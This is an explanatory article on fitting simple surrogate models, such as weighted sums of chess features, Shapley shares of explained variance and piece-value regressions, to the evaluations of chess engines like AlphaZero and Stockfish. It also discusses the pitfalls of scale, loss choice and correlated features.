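# Explaining the evaluations of game-playing agents with simple surrogate models

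## What is a game agent's evaluation, and what is a surrogate model of it?

A surrogate model is a simple model that a person can understand, built to reproduce the outputs of an opaque one. In research on game-playing programs, the opaque model is usually a neural network that scores positions. The surrogate may be a weighted sum of a dozen chess features, a table of what each piece contributes to the score, or a small decision tree. When its scores stay close to the network's, its weights or branches offer a possible explanation of why the network scores one position above another.

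A game agent's evaluation is the score it assigns to a position as a measure of how good the position is for one side. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) credits Claude Shannon's work in 1950 with dividing the choice of a move into a search through possible continuations and an evaluation of positions. Chess programs need the evaluation because they can rarely follow a line of play all the way to checkmate. They stop after some number of moves and estimate how good the resulting position is.

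The FAQ for Stockfish, an open-source chess program (or "engine") that leads most rating lists, describes the basic search procedure, minimax. Suppose White has two moves. After the first, Black can choose between positions with evaluations of +0.2 and +0.9; after the second, between −1.5 and +3.0. Black will pick the lower number each time, so the moves are worth +0.2 and −1.5, and White plays the first. A deeper search repeats this reasoning over more half-moves. Real engines skip most of the possible continuations. At a nominal depth of 50, Stockfish 15.1 considers about 1.5 moves per half-move, out of the twenty to forty usually legal.

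### Pawns and probabilities

Engines have traditionally reported evaluations in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, so +100 means an advantage worth one extra pawn. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) points out that many interfaces give the score from White's perspective, while some tools give it from the perspective of the side to move. Fitting a model to a mixture of the two will produce meaningless results.

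The pawn is an awkward unit. LCZero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020), a post from the developers of the open-source neural engine Leela Chess Zero, gives the reason: a player one pawn down can often hold the game and a player two pawns down has mostly lost it, while the step from ten pawns to eleven makes no difference at all. The alternative is to predict the result. If a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, the evaluation becomes an expected score:

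$$E = P(\text{win}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(\text{draw}).$$

Since July 2019, Leela's networks have predicted the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss separately. A sample output line in the post reports a position as +33 centipawns and gives 395 wins, 324 draws and 281 losses per thousand, which makes an expected score of 0.557. The three probabilities contain information that a single score does not. For example, two games in the final of a 2020-era engine championship both ended in draws, and an expected score near ½ fits both. In one, Leela's draw probability stayed below one half until move 50, although Stockfish had shown 0.0 from move 22. In the other, Leela's output indicated a dead draw from early on.

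Stockfish has since tied its own scale to results. From version 15.1, released in December 2022, the Stockfish team defines +1.00 as a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent, and 0.00 means an almost certain draw. Other sites use other curves. A thread on the Lichess forum, *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, quotes that site's conversion:

$$\text{Win\%} = 50 + 50\left(\frac{2}{1+e^{-0.00368208\,\cdot\,\text{cp}}}-1\right).$$

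This formula converts +100 centipawns to 59%. On Stockfish's curve, +100 means a win in half of games and a draw in nearly all the others, for an expected score of about 75%.

The scale can change even within one engine. A Stockfish code change of 1 September 2026, reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026), altered only the displayed numbers, so that an evaluation previously shown as 78 centipawns is now shown as roughly 100. A researcher who fitted a weighted sum to the displayed centipawns before and after that date would find every weight about 27% larger after the change, even though the network was the same.

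### From named terms to learned networks

For decades programmers wrote evaluations by hand. Stockfish's classical function, as Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, lay it out, is a sum of thirteen named terms:

$$f_{\text{hand}}(x) = c_1(x) + c_2(x) + \dots + c_{13}(x).$$

The terms are material, imbalance, passed pawns, mobility, king safety, threats, space, "winnable" (which lowers the score in endings that are hard to win), and one term each for the quality of the pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Each term encodes some chess theory. Mobility, for instance, counts the safe squares a piece can move to, and imbalance includes a bonus for having both bishops. The program calculates a middlegame value and an endgame value for each term and blends them according to the material left on the board.

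An explanation of a function like this can start by listing the reasons for an evaluation, which are already separate numbers inside the program. Early chess tutors used these numbers. Kerner, in *Case-based evaluation in computer chess* (1994), proposed a model that comments on the most significant features of a position. Sadikov, Možina and colleagues, in *Automated Chess Tutor* (2006), asked what a player is supposed to learn from an evaluation of −0.39. They built a tutor on Crafty, a free engine with a weighted-sum evaluation. The tutor takes the line of play that Crafty predicts, subtracts the feature values at its start from those at its end, and turns the differences into sentences.

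One of their examples comes from a 1994 game between Kasparov and Shirov, in which Crafty preferred a rook move to the knight move under examination. Over the expected line of play, the feature changes in Black's favour included 51 points for "king tropism" (how closely pieces crowd the enemy king), 27 for pawn structure and 15 for the loss of White's knight outpost. Black lost 20 points for giving up the bishop pair. About 25 rules written by chess experts then produced commentary saying that Black has a better pawn structure and more active pieces and White has lost a strong knight, but Black no longer has two bishops and White's remaining bishop has improved. The commentary omits king tropism, the largest single change, because it fell below the experts' threshold for mentioning an initiative against the king. The commentary therefore differed from the engine's calculation, even though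 that calculation was open to inspection.

A neural network's evaluation has no named terms, so none of its internal quantities is labelled "king safety". Stockfish adopted such a network in version 12, using a design called NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network") that came from shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. The network has only a few layers of weights, with separate sub-networks for different numbers of pieces, and is fast enough to run on an ordinary processor at every position the search visits. According to Pálsson and Björnsson, the switch brought an immediate gain of 80 points in Elo, a measure of playing strength.

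AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, uses a much larger network with two outputs. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, write it as

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(\mathbf{z}^0),$$

where $\mathbf{z}^0$ encodes the position and $\theta$ stands for the network's trained parameters. Twenty blocks of layers process the board, and two "heads" read the result. The value head outputs $v$, the expected outcome of the game; the policy head outputs $\mathbf{p}$, a probability for each possible next move. Both learn from games that the program plays against itself: training nudges $v$ towards the actual results and $\mathbf{p}$ towards the moves that search preferred. Leela Chess Zero follows the same plan with its three-way value head. In Go, where draws are rare, the value head of a program such as KataGo gives something close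 to a plain probability of winning.

The Stockfish team kept the hand-written function alongside the network for a while, then announced its removal with version 16.1. The removal matters for nearly all research on chess concepts, because researchers took their definitions from that code. McGrath and colleagues used the sub-functions of Stockfish 8 and added 116 concepts of their own, such as forks and pins. Pálsson and Björnsson worked with version 14.1, which could still run both evaluations, so they could compare the two on the same 100,000 positions. No current release can run both. For Stockfish 19, released in 2026, the developers trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions with scores from a Leela network. A researcher who describes this network in terms of mobility and space is using an outside vocabulary, which is precise only because somebody once had to write it as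 working code. McGrath and colleagues concede that the choice of vocabulary is arbitrary, because other engines and other versions of Stockfish define the terms differently and no grandmaster's judgement coincides with any of the definitions.

### Fitting a simple model to a complicated one

The general recipe has little to do with chess. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, start from a model $f$ that accepts inputs and returns outputs but is otherwise closed. The researcher picks a class $G$ of interpretable models, collects some inputs, records what $f$ returns for them, and trains a member of $G$ on those answers. For a game, let $f(x)$ be the network's evaluation of position $x$, let $c(x) = (c_1(x), \dots, c_k(x))$ be a list of features, and let $D$ be a set of positions. The surrogate is

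$$\hat{g} = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} L\big(g(c(x)),\, f(x)\big),$$

where the loss $L$ measures the miss on a single position, for example by its square. If $G$ contains weighted sums, then $g(c(x)) = b + w_1c_1(x) + \dots + w_kc_k(x)$, and the weights $w_j$ are the explanation. The true result of the game appears nowhere in the formula. A surrogate that copies the network's mistakes is doing its job.

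Each ingredient of a surrogate is a choice that can change the explanation even when the network stays the same. Suppose an evaluation gives White 0 centipawns with no bishops, 300 with one and 650 with two, because two bishops work well together. Black has no bishops, and nothing else varies. The first bishop adds 300 centipawns and the second adds 350, so the value a surrogate assigns to a bishop can depend on how the surrogate is built.

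| Positions in $D$ | Features | Loss | Fitted worth of a bishop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bishop or one, equally often | Number of bishops | Squared | 300 |
| One bishop or two, equally often | Number of bishops | Squared | 350 |
| None, one or two, equally often | Number of bishops | Squared | 325 |
| Ten with none, ten with one, one with two | Number of bishops | Squared | 310 |
| Ten with none, ten with one, one with two | Number of bishops | Absolute | 300 |
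| Any mixture of all three | Number of bishops, and whether White has both | Either | 300, plus 50 for the pair |

All of these answers are calculated correctly. Changing the class $G$ has a more drastic effect, because a decision tree that branches on the number of bishops matches all three evaluations exactly but contains no value for a bishop.

The effect can go beyond a few centipawns and reverse the sign of a coefficient. Poyiadzi and colleagues trained a small neural network on artificial data with two features, then fitted surrogates to it inside circles of different sizes around one fixed point. The first feature's coefficient was positive in the widest circle but negative in the smaller ones, where the surrogates also matched the network better. A reader shown only the surrogate for the widest circle would have learned the wrong direction for the first feature's effect near that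 point.

The scale of $f$ belongs on the same list. By the Lichess formula, a gain of 500 centipawns from a level position raises the winning chances from 50% to 86%, and another 500 raises them only to 98%. Contributions that add up in centipawns therefore cannot add up in winning chances, and differences between positions that are already won will have little effect on a surrogate fitted to probabilities.

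### Which output the surrogate explains

An engine produces at least three things that people would like explained, and it is easy to fit a surrogate to one and then draw conclusions about another. The static evaluation is what the network or hand-written function returns for the current position, with no look-ahead. The searched score is the number a chess website shows, and in plain minimax it is the static evaluation of a position several moves down the expected line. The chosen move is the one the engine picks over the alternatives.

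The gap between the static evaluation and the searched score is widest in the middle of an exchange. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, a count of material puts White nine pawns ahead, while a search one half-move deep puts the players level. Sadikov and colleagues therefore required quiet positions at both ends of the line they described. McGrath and colleagues add that Stockfish searches exchanges more deeply, so its evaluation function can ignore a hanging queen, whereas AlphaZero's network has to do some of that look-ahead itself. Recent versions of Stockfish widen the gap further. The Stockfish team explains that in version 18 the search corrects evaluations using patterns it has encountered while searching. Pálsson and Björnsson fitted their surrogates to static evaluations, and McGrath and colleagues studied AlphaZero's network without its search. Their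 findings therefore concern the network's first estimate and do not directly explain the +0.4 that a player sees after a minute of analysis.

A surrogate of the value head explains the choice of a move even less directly, because the choice depends only on differences between evaluations. If every legal move leaves White a rook ahead, material dominates the evaluation but doesn't affect the choice. The surrogate can explain the choice between moves $a$ and $b$ through the difference $g(c(x_a)) - g(c(x_b))$, where $x_a$ and $x_b$ are the resulting positions and everything they share cancels out. The choice may depend on a difference of a few centipawns, which is well within the surrogate's error.

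### Global surrogates, local surrogates and probes

A global surrogate approximates the agent's evaluations of every position in a dataset, such as the 100,000 that Pálsson and Björnsson used. A local surrogate covers one position and altered versions of it, made for instance by removing pieces from the board. Narrowing the range of positions usually allows a simpler model or a closer match, as Poyiadzi and colleagues show, but the explanation then applies to less of the game. They call the size of this range *coverage* and trade it off against simplicity and fidelity, which is how closely the surrogate matches the agent's evaluations.

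A surrogate predicts the network's output from concepts, while a probe uses similar statistics to predict a concept from the network's internal activations (16,384 numbers after each block in AlphaZero). The aim of a probe is to find out whether that information is accessible in the network. McGrath and colleagues used both methods, as did Pálsson and Björnsson, and the two kinds of result can differ. A concept may be easy to recover from the activations but have no influence on the evaluation, and a feature may get a large weight in a surrogate only because it tends to occur together with whatever the network does compute.

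## How is a linear surrogate fitted, and what do its weights say?

A linear surrogate is a weighted sum of features. McGrath and colleagues fitted one to AlphaZero's value head. They repeated the fit on checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at different stages of training, so their results also show when each feature began to predict the network's evaluations.

Their formula is

$$\hat v(x) = \tanh\big(w_1c_1(x) + \dots + w_kc_k(x) + b\big),$$

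with features $c_j$, weights $w_j$ and a constant $b$ as in the previous section. The features compare the player to move with the opponent. When the two sides are level on all of them, only $b$ remains, and it can absorb the advantage of having the move.

The hyperbolic tangent, $\tanh(s) = (e^s - e^{-s})/(e^s + e^{-s})$, converts any number into one between −1 and 1. AlphaZero's values lie in the same range, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and its value head also ends with a tanh. A plain weighted sum has no upper limit, so it could give a player with two extra queens a value well above 1. The Lichess formula in the previous section uses the same curve. When its winning percentage is rescaled to run from −1 to 1, the formula becomes $\tanh(0.00184 \cdot \text{cp})$, and an extra pawn adds about 0.18 to the number inside the brackets.

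Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fit gives a pawn a weight of 0.15 and a knight a weight of 0.45, with $b = 0$. For a player who is one knight up and two pawns down,

$$\hat v = \tanh(0.45 - 2 \times 0.15) = \tanh(0.15) \approx 0.149,$$

which corresponds to an expected score of about 57%. A player who is simply one pawn up gets the same value. Dividing both weights by the pawn weight gives 1 for the pawn and 3 for the knight, so in this surrogate a knight is worth three pawns.

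That exchange rate applies in every position, but a pawn's effect on the value varies, because the weights are constant only inside the brackets. From a level position, an extra pawn raises the value by 0.149. For a player already nine pawns ahead, it raises the value from 0.874 to 0.905, about a fifth as much.

### Why the choice of loss changes the piece values

McGrath and colleagues trained the surrogate on 100,000 positions and set aside another 30,000 for testing. The positions came from ChessBase, an archive of human games, so the weights describe how AlphaZero evaluates positions that people reach. The mix of positions in AlphaZero's own games may be different.

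The researchers minimised the absolute error because squared error had underestimated the piece weights. When many positions have identical features but different values, squared error pulls the surrogate's output towards the mean of those values, while absolute error pulls it towards the median. A few positions where the piece count is badly misleading can shift the mean substantially without changing the median.

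Unfinished exchanges, like the one in the previous section, produce plenty of such positions. Suppose that in one position out of ten the opponent is about to win the material back, and the network correctly gives that position a value of 0. In the other nine, its values follow weights of 0.15 for a pawn, 0.45 for a knight and 1.35 for a queen. Fitting each weight to its own ten positions gives these results:

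| Lead on the count | Value in nine positions of ten | Mean value of all ten | Weight from absolute error | Weight from squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pawn | 0.149 | 0.134 | 0.15 | 0.135 |
| One knight | 0.422 | 0.380 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| One queen | 0.874 | 0.787 | 1.35 | 1.06 |

Squared error lowers every weight in this example, the queen's most of all. The tanh curve is nearly flat at high values, so a modest drop in the mean value requires a large drop in the weight. Dividing by the pawn weight doesn't correct this, and the queen comes out at 7.9 pawns instead of 9.

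### Piece values during training

In their first experiment, McGrath and colleagues gave the surrogate only five features: the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. They kept only positions in which at least one of these differences was nonzero. Excluding the other positions loses little, because all five features are zero when material is equal, so the surrogate returns $\tanh(b)$ whatever the piece weights are. But this also means the surrogate cannot explain the evaluation of a position with equal material, where a player most needs to know what else matters.

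At each checkpoint, the researchers divided the weights by the pawn weight. The ratios approached the customary piece values after about 128,000 of one million training steps. The most familiar set of values, which beginners learn, counts a knight or bishop as 3 pawns, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026), in *PAWN*, trace this set to the Modenese School of the 18th century. AlphaZero's evaluations came to reflect roughly these values, although it had been given no human games or table of piece values.

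The ratios don't show how much material matters overall. If every piece weight doubled, the surrogate's values would move much closer to certain wins and losses, but a knight would still be worth three pawns. The ratios are also unreliable early in training, because the pawn weight is close to zero until the network learns that pawns matter, and dividing by it can produce almost any number.

### Six Stockfish concepts on a common scale

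The second experiment replaced the piece counts with six terms from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation: material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space. These terms differ in typical size, and if one usually varies by hundreds of points and another by ten, their weights per point cannot show which matters more to the evaluation.

McGrath and colleagues therefore divided each concept by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies across the positions. If $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of concept $j$, then

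$$w_j c_j = (w_j \sigma_j) \cdot \frac{c_j}{\sigma_j},$$

so the new weight is the old one multiplied by $\sigma_j$. The surrogate's outputs stay the same. Each weight now gives the effect of a difference of typical size in that concept.

What counts as typical depends on the dataset. Suppose each extra pawn's worth of material always adds 0.15 to the sum. In a collection of lopsided amateur games, where the standard deviation of material is three pawns, the scaled weight is 0.45. In a collection of grandmaster openings, where it is half a pawn, the scaled weight is 0.075, even though the network treats material the same way in both. A small scaled weight can therefore mean either that the network's values barely respond to a concept or that the concept barely varies in the chosen positions.

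In the preprint, material gains weight at about 16,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility gain weight from about 32,000 steps. Space gains a little weight late in training, and imbalance gains almost none.

The version that McGrath and colleagues published in the journal *PNAS* in 2022 gives different times. It computes 95% confidence intervals for the weights from three training runs with different random starting points, and reports when each weight first differs significantly from zero. The weights for material and space become significant at 2,000 steps. Those for king safety, threats and mobility become significant only after 8,000 steps and grow substantially from 32,000. Imbalance receives a tiny weight at 32,000 steps, which soon falls back to about zero.

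The two accounts probably disagree partly because they use different criteria, since a weight can be reliably different from zero and still be very small. That would explain why material enters at 2,000 steps in one account and 16,000 in the other, and it may explain why they describe space differently. The order in which concepts enter is more reliable than the exact dates. In both accounts, material enters before king safety, threats and mobility, and these three grow from about 32,000 steps.

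An assessment by Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's co-authors, supports the same order. Before seeing the other results, he studied games between copies of AlphaZero from different points in a training run. He judged that the copy from 16,000 steps had only a crude understanding of material and lost games through bad exchanges. The copy from 32,000 steps handled material well and beat the earlier one in all 100 games. The copy from 64,000 steps then won 79 games against the one from 32,000, drew 20 and lost one, and Kramnik saw the main difference in its understanding of king safety. His assessment adds to the evidence from the regression because he studied complete play, with search, while the regression covers only the value head.

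The near-zero weight for imbalance is harder to interpret because imbalance, like material, depends on which pieces each side has. When features overlap like this, a weighted sum can divide credit between them in more than one way, as the next section explains.

### What the weights leave unproved

Neither the preprint nor the main text of the journal article reports how closely the surrogate matched AlphaZero on positions outside its training set, so a reader cannot tell how much of the network's evaluation the reported weights account for.

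The confidence intervals measure only how much the weights vary between training runs, and the weights can be stable even when the surrogate is inaccurate. Suppose that among positions with one extra pawn, a third have a value of −0.35, a third 0.15 and a third 0.65. The surrogate will predict 0.15 in run after run, with an average error of 0.33.

It also remains open whether the fit got better or worse as AlphaZero improved. The weight for king safety might rise because the six concepts explain more of the evaluation, or because the network's evaluations have become more extreme in general. When they move from zero towards −1 and 1, the surrogate needs larger weights overall. The piece-count experiment removes this effect by dividing by the pawn weight. The six-concept experiment has no such common unit, although more extreme evaluations would not by themselves explain why some concepts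 gain weight much earlier than others.

The regression shows that, as expected, AlphaZero's values on positions from human games tend to be higher for the side with more material, a safer king and more mobile pieces. The associations with king safety and mobility become strong later in training than the association with material.

### Piece values under altered rules

The piece-count model had already served a practical purpose. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, trained AlphaZero from scratch on ordinary chess and on nine variants with altered rules. Nobody has centuries of experience with these variants, so a player who tries one has no idea whether to give up a bishop for two pawns. To provide a rough guide, the researchers generated 10,000 games of AlphaZero against itself for each set of rules, at about one second per move, and fitted

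$$g_w(x) = \tanh(w^{\top}d),$$

where $d$ contains the five differences in piece numbers and a constant term.

They fitted this formula to the final results of the games, coded as 1, 0 and −1, instead of to the value head's outputs. Strictly speaking, it therefore models how AlphaZero's games end, with search included, and is not a surrogate for the network's evaluation. The two are closely related, since the value head is trained to predict results. But where the value head is wrong about a kind of position, only a surrogate has to reproduce the error.

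The change of target also reverses the argument about which loss function to use. Tomašev and colleagues used squared error, which is the sensible choice for game results. Suppose a player with an extra pawn wins 30 games out of 100 and draws the other 70. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0, the mean result is 0.3, a fair measure of the advantage. The median result is a draw, so a model fitted to these games by absolute error would give the pawn no value.

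After division by the pawn weight, the estimates were as follows:

| Variant | Change to the rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | None | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| No castling | Castling is illegal | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| No castling (10) | Castling is illegal for the first ten moves | 3.14 | 3.40 | 5.37 | 9.85 |
| Pawn one square | Pawns never move two squares | 2.95 | 3.14 | 5.36 | 9.62 |
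| Stalemate = win | Forcing stalemate wins the game | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Self-capture | Players may capture their own pieces | 3.10 | 3.22 | 5.34 | 9.42 |
| Pawn-back | Pawns may also move one square backwards | 2.65 | 2.85 | 4.67 | 9.39 |
| Semi-torpedo | Pawns may move two squares from their second or third rank | 2.72 | 2.95 | 4.69 | 8.30 |
| Torpedo | Pawns may move two squares from anywhere | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
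| Pawn-sideways | Pawns may also move one square sideways | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

Piece values change most in the variants where pawns gain mobility. In Torpedo chess, the knight, bishop and queen each keep about three quarters of their classical value. A stronger pawn would be enough to produce this drop, because values are measured in pawns. If a pawn becomes worth a third more, the measured values of the other pieces fall by a quarter. But the rook keeps only 64% of its value, so a stronger pawn cannot be the only cause. In Pawn-sideways chess the drops are larger, and the rook again loses more than the other pieces. The ratios alone cannot show whether pawns became stronger or the other pieces became weaker, although in both variants the rules change only how pawns move.

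Tomašev and colleagues argue that the new values are probably about right because the same method gives familiar values for classical chess. They also observe that in Pawn-sideways chess AlphaZero often exchanges a knight or bishop for two pawns, which fits the estimated values of 1.80 pawns for a knight and 1.98 for a bishop. They warn against treating the numbers as a gold standard, since AlphaZero's games last longer than human games and do not cover the full variety of human play.

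Their classical rook illustrates the warning, since its value of 5.63 pawns lies just outside the range of 4.5 to 5.5 that they give for existing systems. *On The Value of Chess Squares* (Gupta, Maharaj and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2022 study on Lichess that used a similar approach and found 3.16 for a knight, 3.28 for a bishop, 4.93 for a rook and 9.82 for a queen. That rook is worth 0.7 pawns less under the same rules. The table of variants also has no margins of error, so a difference as small as that between 3.05 and 2.97 for the knight may mean nothing.

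### What a weight averages over

A knight's value of 3.05 is an average over a particular set of games. With the numbers of other pieces held fixed, one extra knight was associated with as large a shift inside the tanh as 3.05 extra pawns. The regression holds those numbers fixed arithmetically, by comparing different positions rather than by removing a knight and replaying the game. The positions may also differ in ways the features don't capture, such as king safety or pawn quality.

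A player may be a knight ahead because the opponent blundered or sacrificed the knight for an attack. If such sacrifices are common, the player with the extra knight will often face a dangerous attack, which lowers the knight's weight. The weight still summarizes the positions correctly, but it would be a poor estimate of what a knight is worth when the opponent gets nothing in return.

Gupta and colleagues hold much less fixed. They wanted to know the value of a particular piece on a particular square, such as a White knight on f5. They took positions from more than 2,000 grandmaster games and assigned each position's Stockfish evaluation to the pieces on the board. A small neural network, with layers of 64 and 32 units, learned to predict the evaluation from a piece's colour, type and square. One passage describes the target as "centipawn loss", which measures how much worse a player's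 moves are than the engine's, but the account of how they built the dataset shows that it is the position's evaluation.

Since the network receives one piece at a time and trains on squared error, the best it can do for a White knight on f5 is to return the average evaluation of all the positions that contain one. Despite the neural network, the result is a smoothed table of averages. The difference from a regression weight shows up in a small invented example. Let a knight on f5 be worth 50 centipawns and an extra pawn 100, with nothing else affecting the evaluation:

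| | Positions | Of which with an extra pawn | Average evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight on f5 | 100 | 60 | 110 |
| No knight on f5 | 100 | 20 | 20 |

The method of Gupta and colleagues would give the knight on f5 a value of 110 centipawns. Subtracting the average for the other positions would reduce this to 90. A weighted sum that includes the extra pawn as a second feature would recover the correct 50.

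Many of Gupta and colleagues' findings agree with what chess teachers say. White's winning chances are lowest with a knight on a1 or h1, and they tend to rise as the knight advances. Pawns gain value once they cross the fourth rank, and central pawns do better than those at the edge. Gupta and colleagues attribute the pattern for knights to mobility, since a knight in the corner reaches few squares. Mobility is surely part of the explanation, but the averages would look similar if players mostly retreated knights to the corner when they were already in trouble. A White knight that arrives on a8 has often just captured a rook there, so the average for a8 can be high even though it is one of the worst squares for a knight.

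The same difficulty affects a result they present as new, that advanced pawns on the kingside are more threatening than those on the queenside. Players may push their kingside pawns because they already have a promising attack. For the knight on f5, they looked at more than 2,000 of Magnus Carlsen's games, found that the evaluations favored White, and concluded that a knight there often confers an advantage. But Carlsen was the world champion for most of the period, so he would probably stand better in many positions without a knight on f5. Isolating the knight's contribution would require comparing these positions with similar ones from his games where the knight stood elsewhere.

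Tang and colleagues measured how much a fixed value for each square leaves out. They retrained the network design of Gupta and colleagues to predict how much Stockfish 17's evaluation changes when a piece is removed from the board, a target that does isolate the piece. They tested the predictions on games not used for training, although 6–8% of the test positions also occurred in the training games because of shared openings. The average error was 84 centipawns on a collection of Carlsen's games and 78 on classical games between grandmasters. A larger network and extra information about the piece's location reduced these errors by less than one centipawn. Adding a numerical summary of the whole board reduced them to 73 and 65 centipawns for the best of nine designs.

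One example compares two Black bishops, both on g7 but in different positions. White's pawns on d4, e5 and f4 block one bishop's diagonal, while the other bishop has an open diagonal and takes part in an attack. The models given only the piece and its square assigned both bishops −539 centipawns, negative because the scores are from White's side. The model given the whole board assigned −453 to the blocked bishop and −950 to the active one.

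## How is credit divided among features that overlap?

A player with an extra rook usually also has more safe squares to move to and more attacks on enemy pieces. These advantages correspond to the material, mobility and threats terms in Stockfish's hand-written evaluation, and a network that scores the position highly could be responding to any of them. A linear surrogate has to divide the credit among them, and its weights become unreliable when the features are strongly correlated.

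Two features overlap completely when they are the same feature listed twice. If the best weight for material is 0.6, a surrogate with two copies of material fits equally well with weights of 0.6 and 0, 0.3 and 0.3, or 5 and −4.4, because the data determine only the sum. If two features are merely similar, their weights depend on the minority of positions where they differ. *Regression with Highly Correlated Predictors* explains that the weights become more sensitive to small changes in the data as the correlation grows.

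Statisticians measure the problem with the variance inflation factor,

$$\text{VIF}_j = \frac{1}{1-R_j^2},$$

where $R_j^2$ is the proportion of feature $j$'s variance that the other features can predict. For two features with a correlation of 0.95, the factor is about 10, which makes the standard error of each weight about three times as large as it would be without the overlap. *Linear regression reporting practices for health researchers* (2025) gives 10 as the usual warning level and adds that values as low as 3 can indicate trouble.

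### Sharing out the explained variance

Another way to divide the credit is to ask how much each feature improves the surrogate's fit. The usual measure of fit is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_x \big(f(x)-\hat g(x)\big)^2}{\sum_x \big(f(x)-\bar f\big)^2},$$

where $\bar f$ is the average evaluation. A surrogate that reproduces every evaluation exactly has an $R^2$ of 1, and one that always returns the average has an $R^2$ of 0. An $R^2$ of 0.70 means that the surrogate explains 70% of the variance.

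When features are uncorrelated, each one adds a fixed amount to $R^2$. When they overlap, the gain depends on which features are already in the surrogate. In an invented example, material alone explains 0.60 of the variance, mobility alone explains 0.50, and the two together explain 0.70:

| Order of entry | Gain from material | Gain from mobility |
|---|---|---|
| Material, then mobility | 0.60 | 0.10 |
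| Mobility, then material | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The averages in the last row are the features' Shapley values, and they add up to 0.70. Lloyd Shapley introduced the idea in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. For a list $K$ of $k$ features, the formula is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq K\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(k-|S|-1)!}{k!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\}) - v(S)\big].$$

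Here $S$ is any set of features that excludes $j$, and $v(S)$ is the $R^2$ of a surrogate fitted with only the features in $S$. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in $S$ come before $j$.

Grömping (2007), in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, traces this use of the average to a 1980 statistics textbook and lists several later reinventions. In one of these, *Analysis of regression in game theory approach*, Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001) offered it as a remedy for correlated predictors.

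A share, unlike a weight, doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the predicted evaluation. If every quantity is scaled to a standard deviation of 1, two different surrogates match the $R^2$ values in the example. With a correlation of 0.58 between the features, the weights are 0.55 for material and 0.39 for mobility. With a correlation of 0.98, they are 2.55 and −1.80. In both cases the shares are 0.40 for material and 0.30 for mobility, although in the second surrogate extra mobility lowers the predicted evaluation when material stays the same.

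A feature can also receive a share even if the evaluation doesn't use it. Suppose the evaluation equals material exactly, and mobility has a correlation of 0.7 with material. Mobility explains 0.49 of the variance when it enters first and adds nothing when it enters second, so its share is the average, 0.245.

Grömping defends giving a share to a variable with a weight of zero when the aim is to find causes, because the variable may still influence the outcome through other variables. For example, mobile pieces may go on to win material. But a static evaluation is calculated from a single position, and in this example the calculation doesn't use mobility, so the correct share for mobility would be zero if the aim is to learn what the function computes.

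A rule that Barry Feldman proposed in 2005 does give zero in such cases. It gives more weight to orders in which the features with the most to add come first, instead of counting all orders equally. In the earlier example, the order beginning with material gets twice the weight of the other, and the shares become 0.47 and 0.23. In Grömping's simulations, Feldman's shares often vary more from sample to sample than those from equal weighting, especially when the features are positively correlated.

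### Surrogates for Stockfish's two evaluations

In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson used both weights and Shapley shares to compare Stockfish's hand-written evaluation with its neural one. They randomly sampled 100,000 positions from a dataset generated by Leela Chess Zero. They fitted a weighted sum of the thirteen hand-written terms to each function's static evaluations by ordinary least squares, which minimises the total squared error.

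The hand-written evaluation is a useful comparison because it is the sum of these same terms, each with a weight of 1, so the correct surrogate is known in advance. A poor fit would have pointed to a mistake in the features or the fitting, but the surrogate reached an $R^2$ of 0.999. The network's surrogate reached only 0.497, so even the best weighted sum of the thirteen terms leaves about half of the variance in the network's evaluations unexplained. Its weights also can't be checked against correct ones, since the network may not compute these terms at all.

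Success with the hand-written evaluation therefore doesn't mean that the weights fitted to the network are reliable. Overlap does little harm when an evaluation is exactly a sum of the listed features, because only the true weights reproduce it. But when the features leave half the variance unexplained, their weights can also reflect things missing from the list. If the network rewards a kind of king safety that Stockfish's term doesn't measure, and players with safe kings also tend to have mobile pieces, the weight on mobility will include some of the effect of king safety.

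Collecting more positions of the same kind would not solve this. With 100,000 independent positions, a variance inflation factor of 10, and every quantity scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of a weight would already be about 0.007. A different mix of positions could change the weights by much more.

Pálsson and Björnsson found that the two sets of weights differed most for winnable, space and king safety, which all had lower weights for the network. They also fitted piece counts. Both evaluations gave piece values close to the textbook ones, slightly higher for the hand-written function and slightly lower for the network. In both, the pieces lost value relative to pawns as the game went on. They repeated the fit with absolute error because of the problem that McGrath and colleagues had reported. Squared error did give slightly lower piece values, but the comparison between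 the two evaluations stayed the same.

Another surrogate of the network dealt with overlap by removing features. It used the piece counts instead of material, left out imbalance, and added simple facts such as whether a player has two bishops or doubled pawns (two pawns on the same file). Its weights favoured a player who had the bishop pair, controlled an open file, had connected rooks or faced an opponent with doubled pawns.

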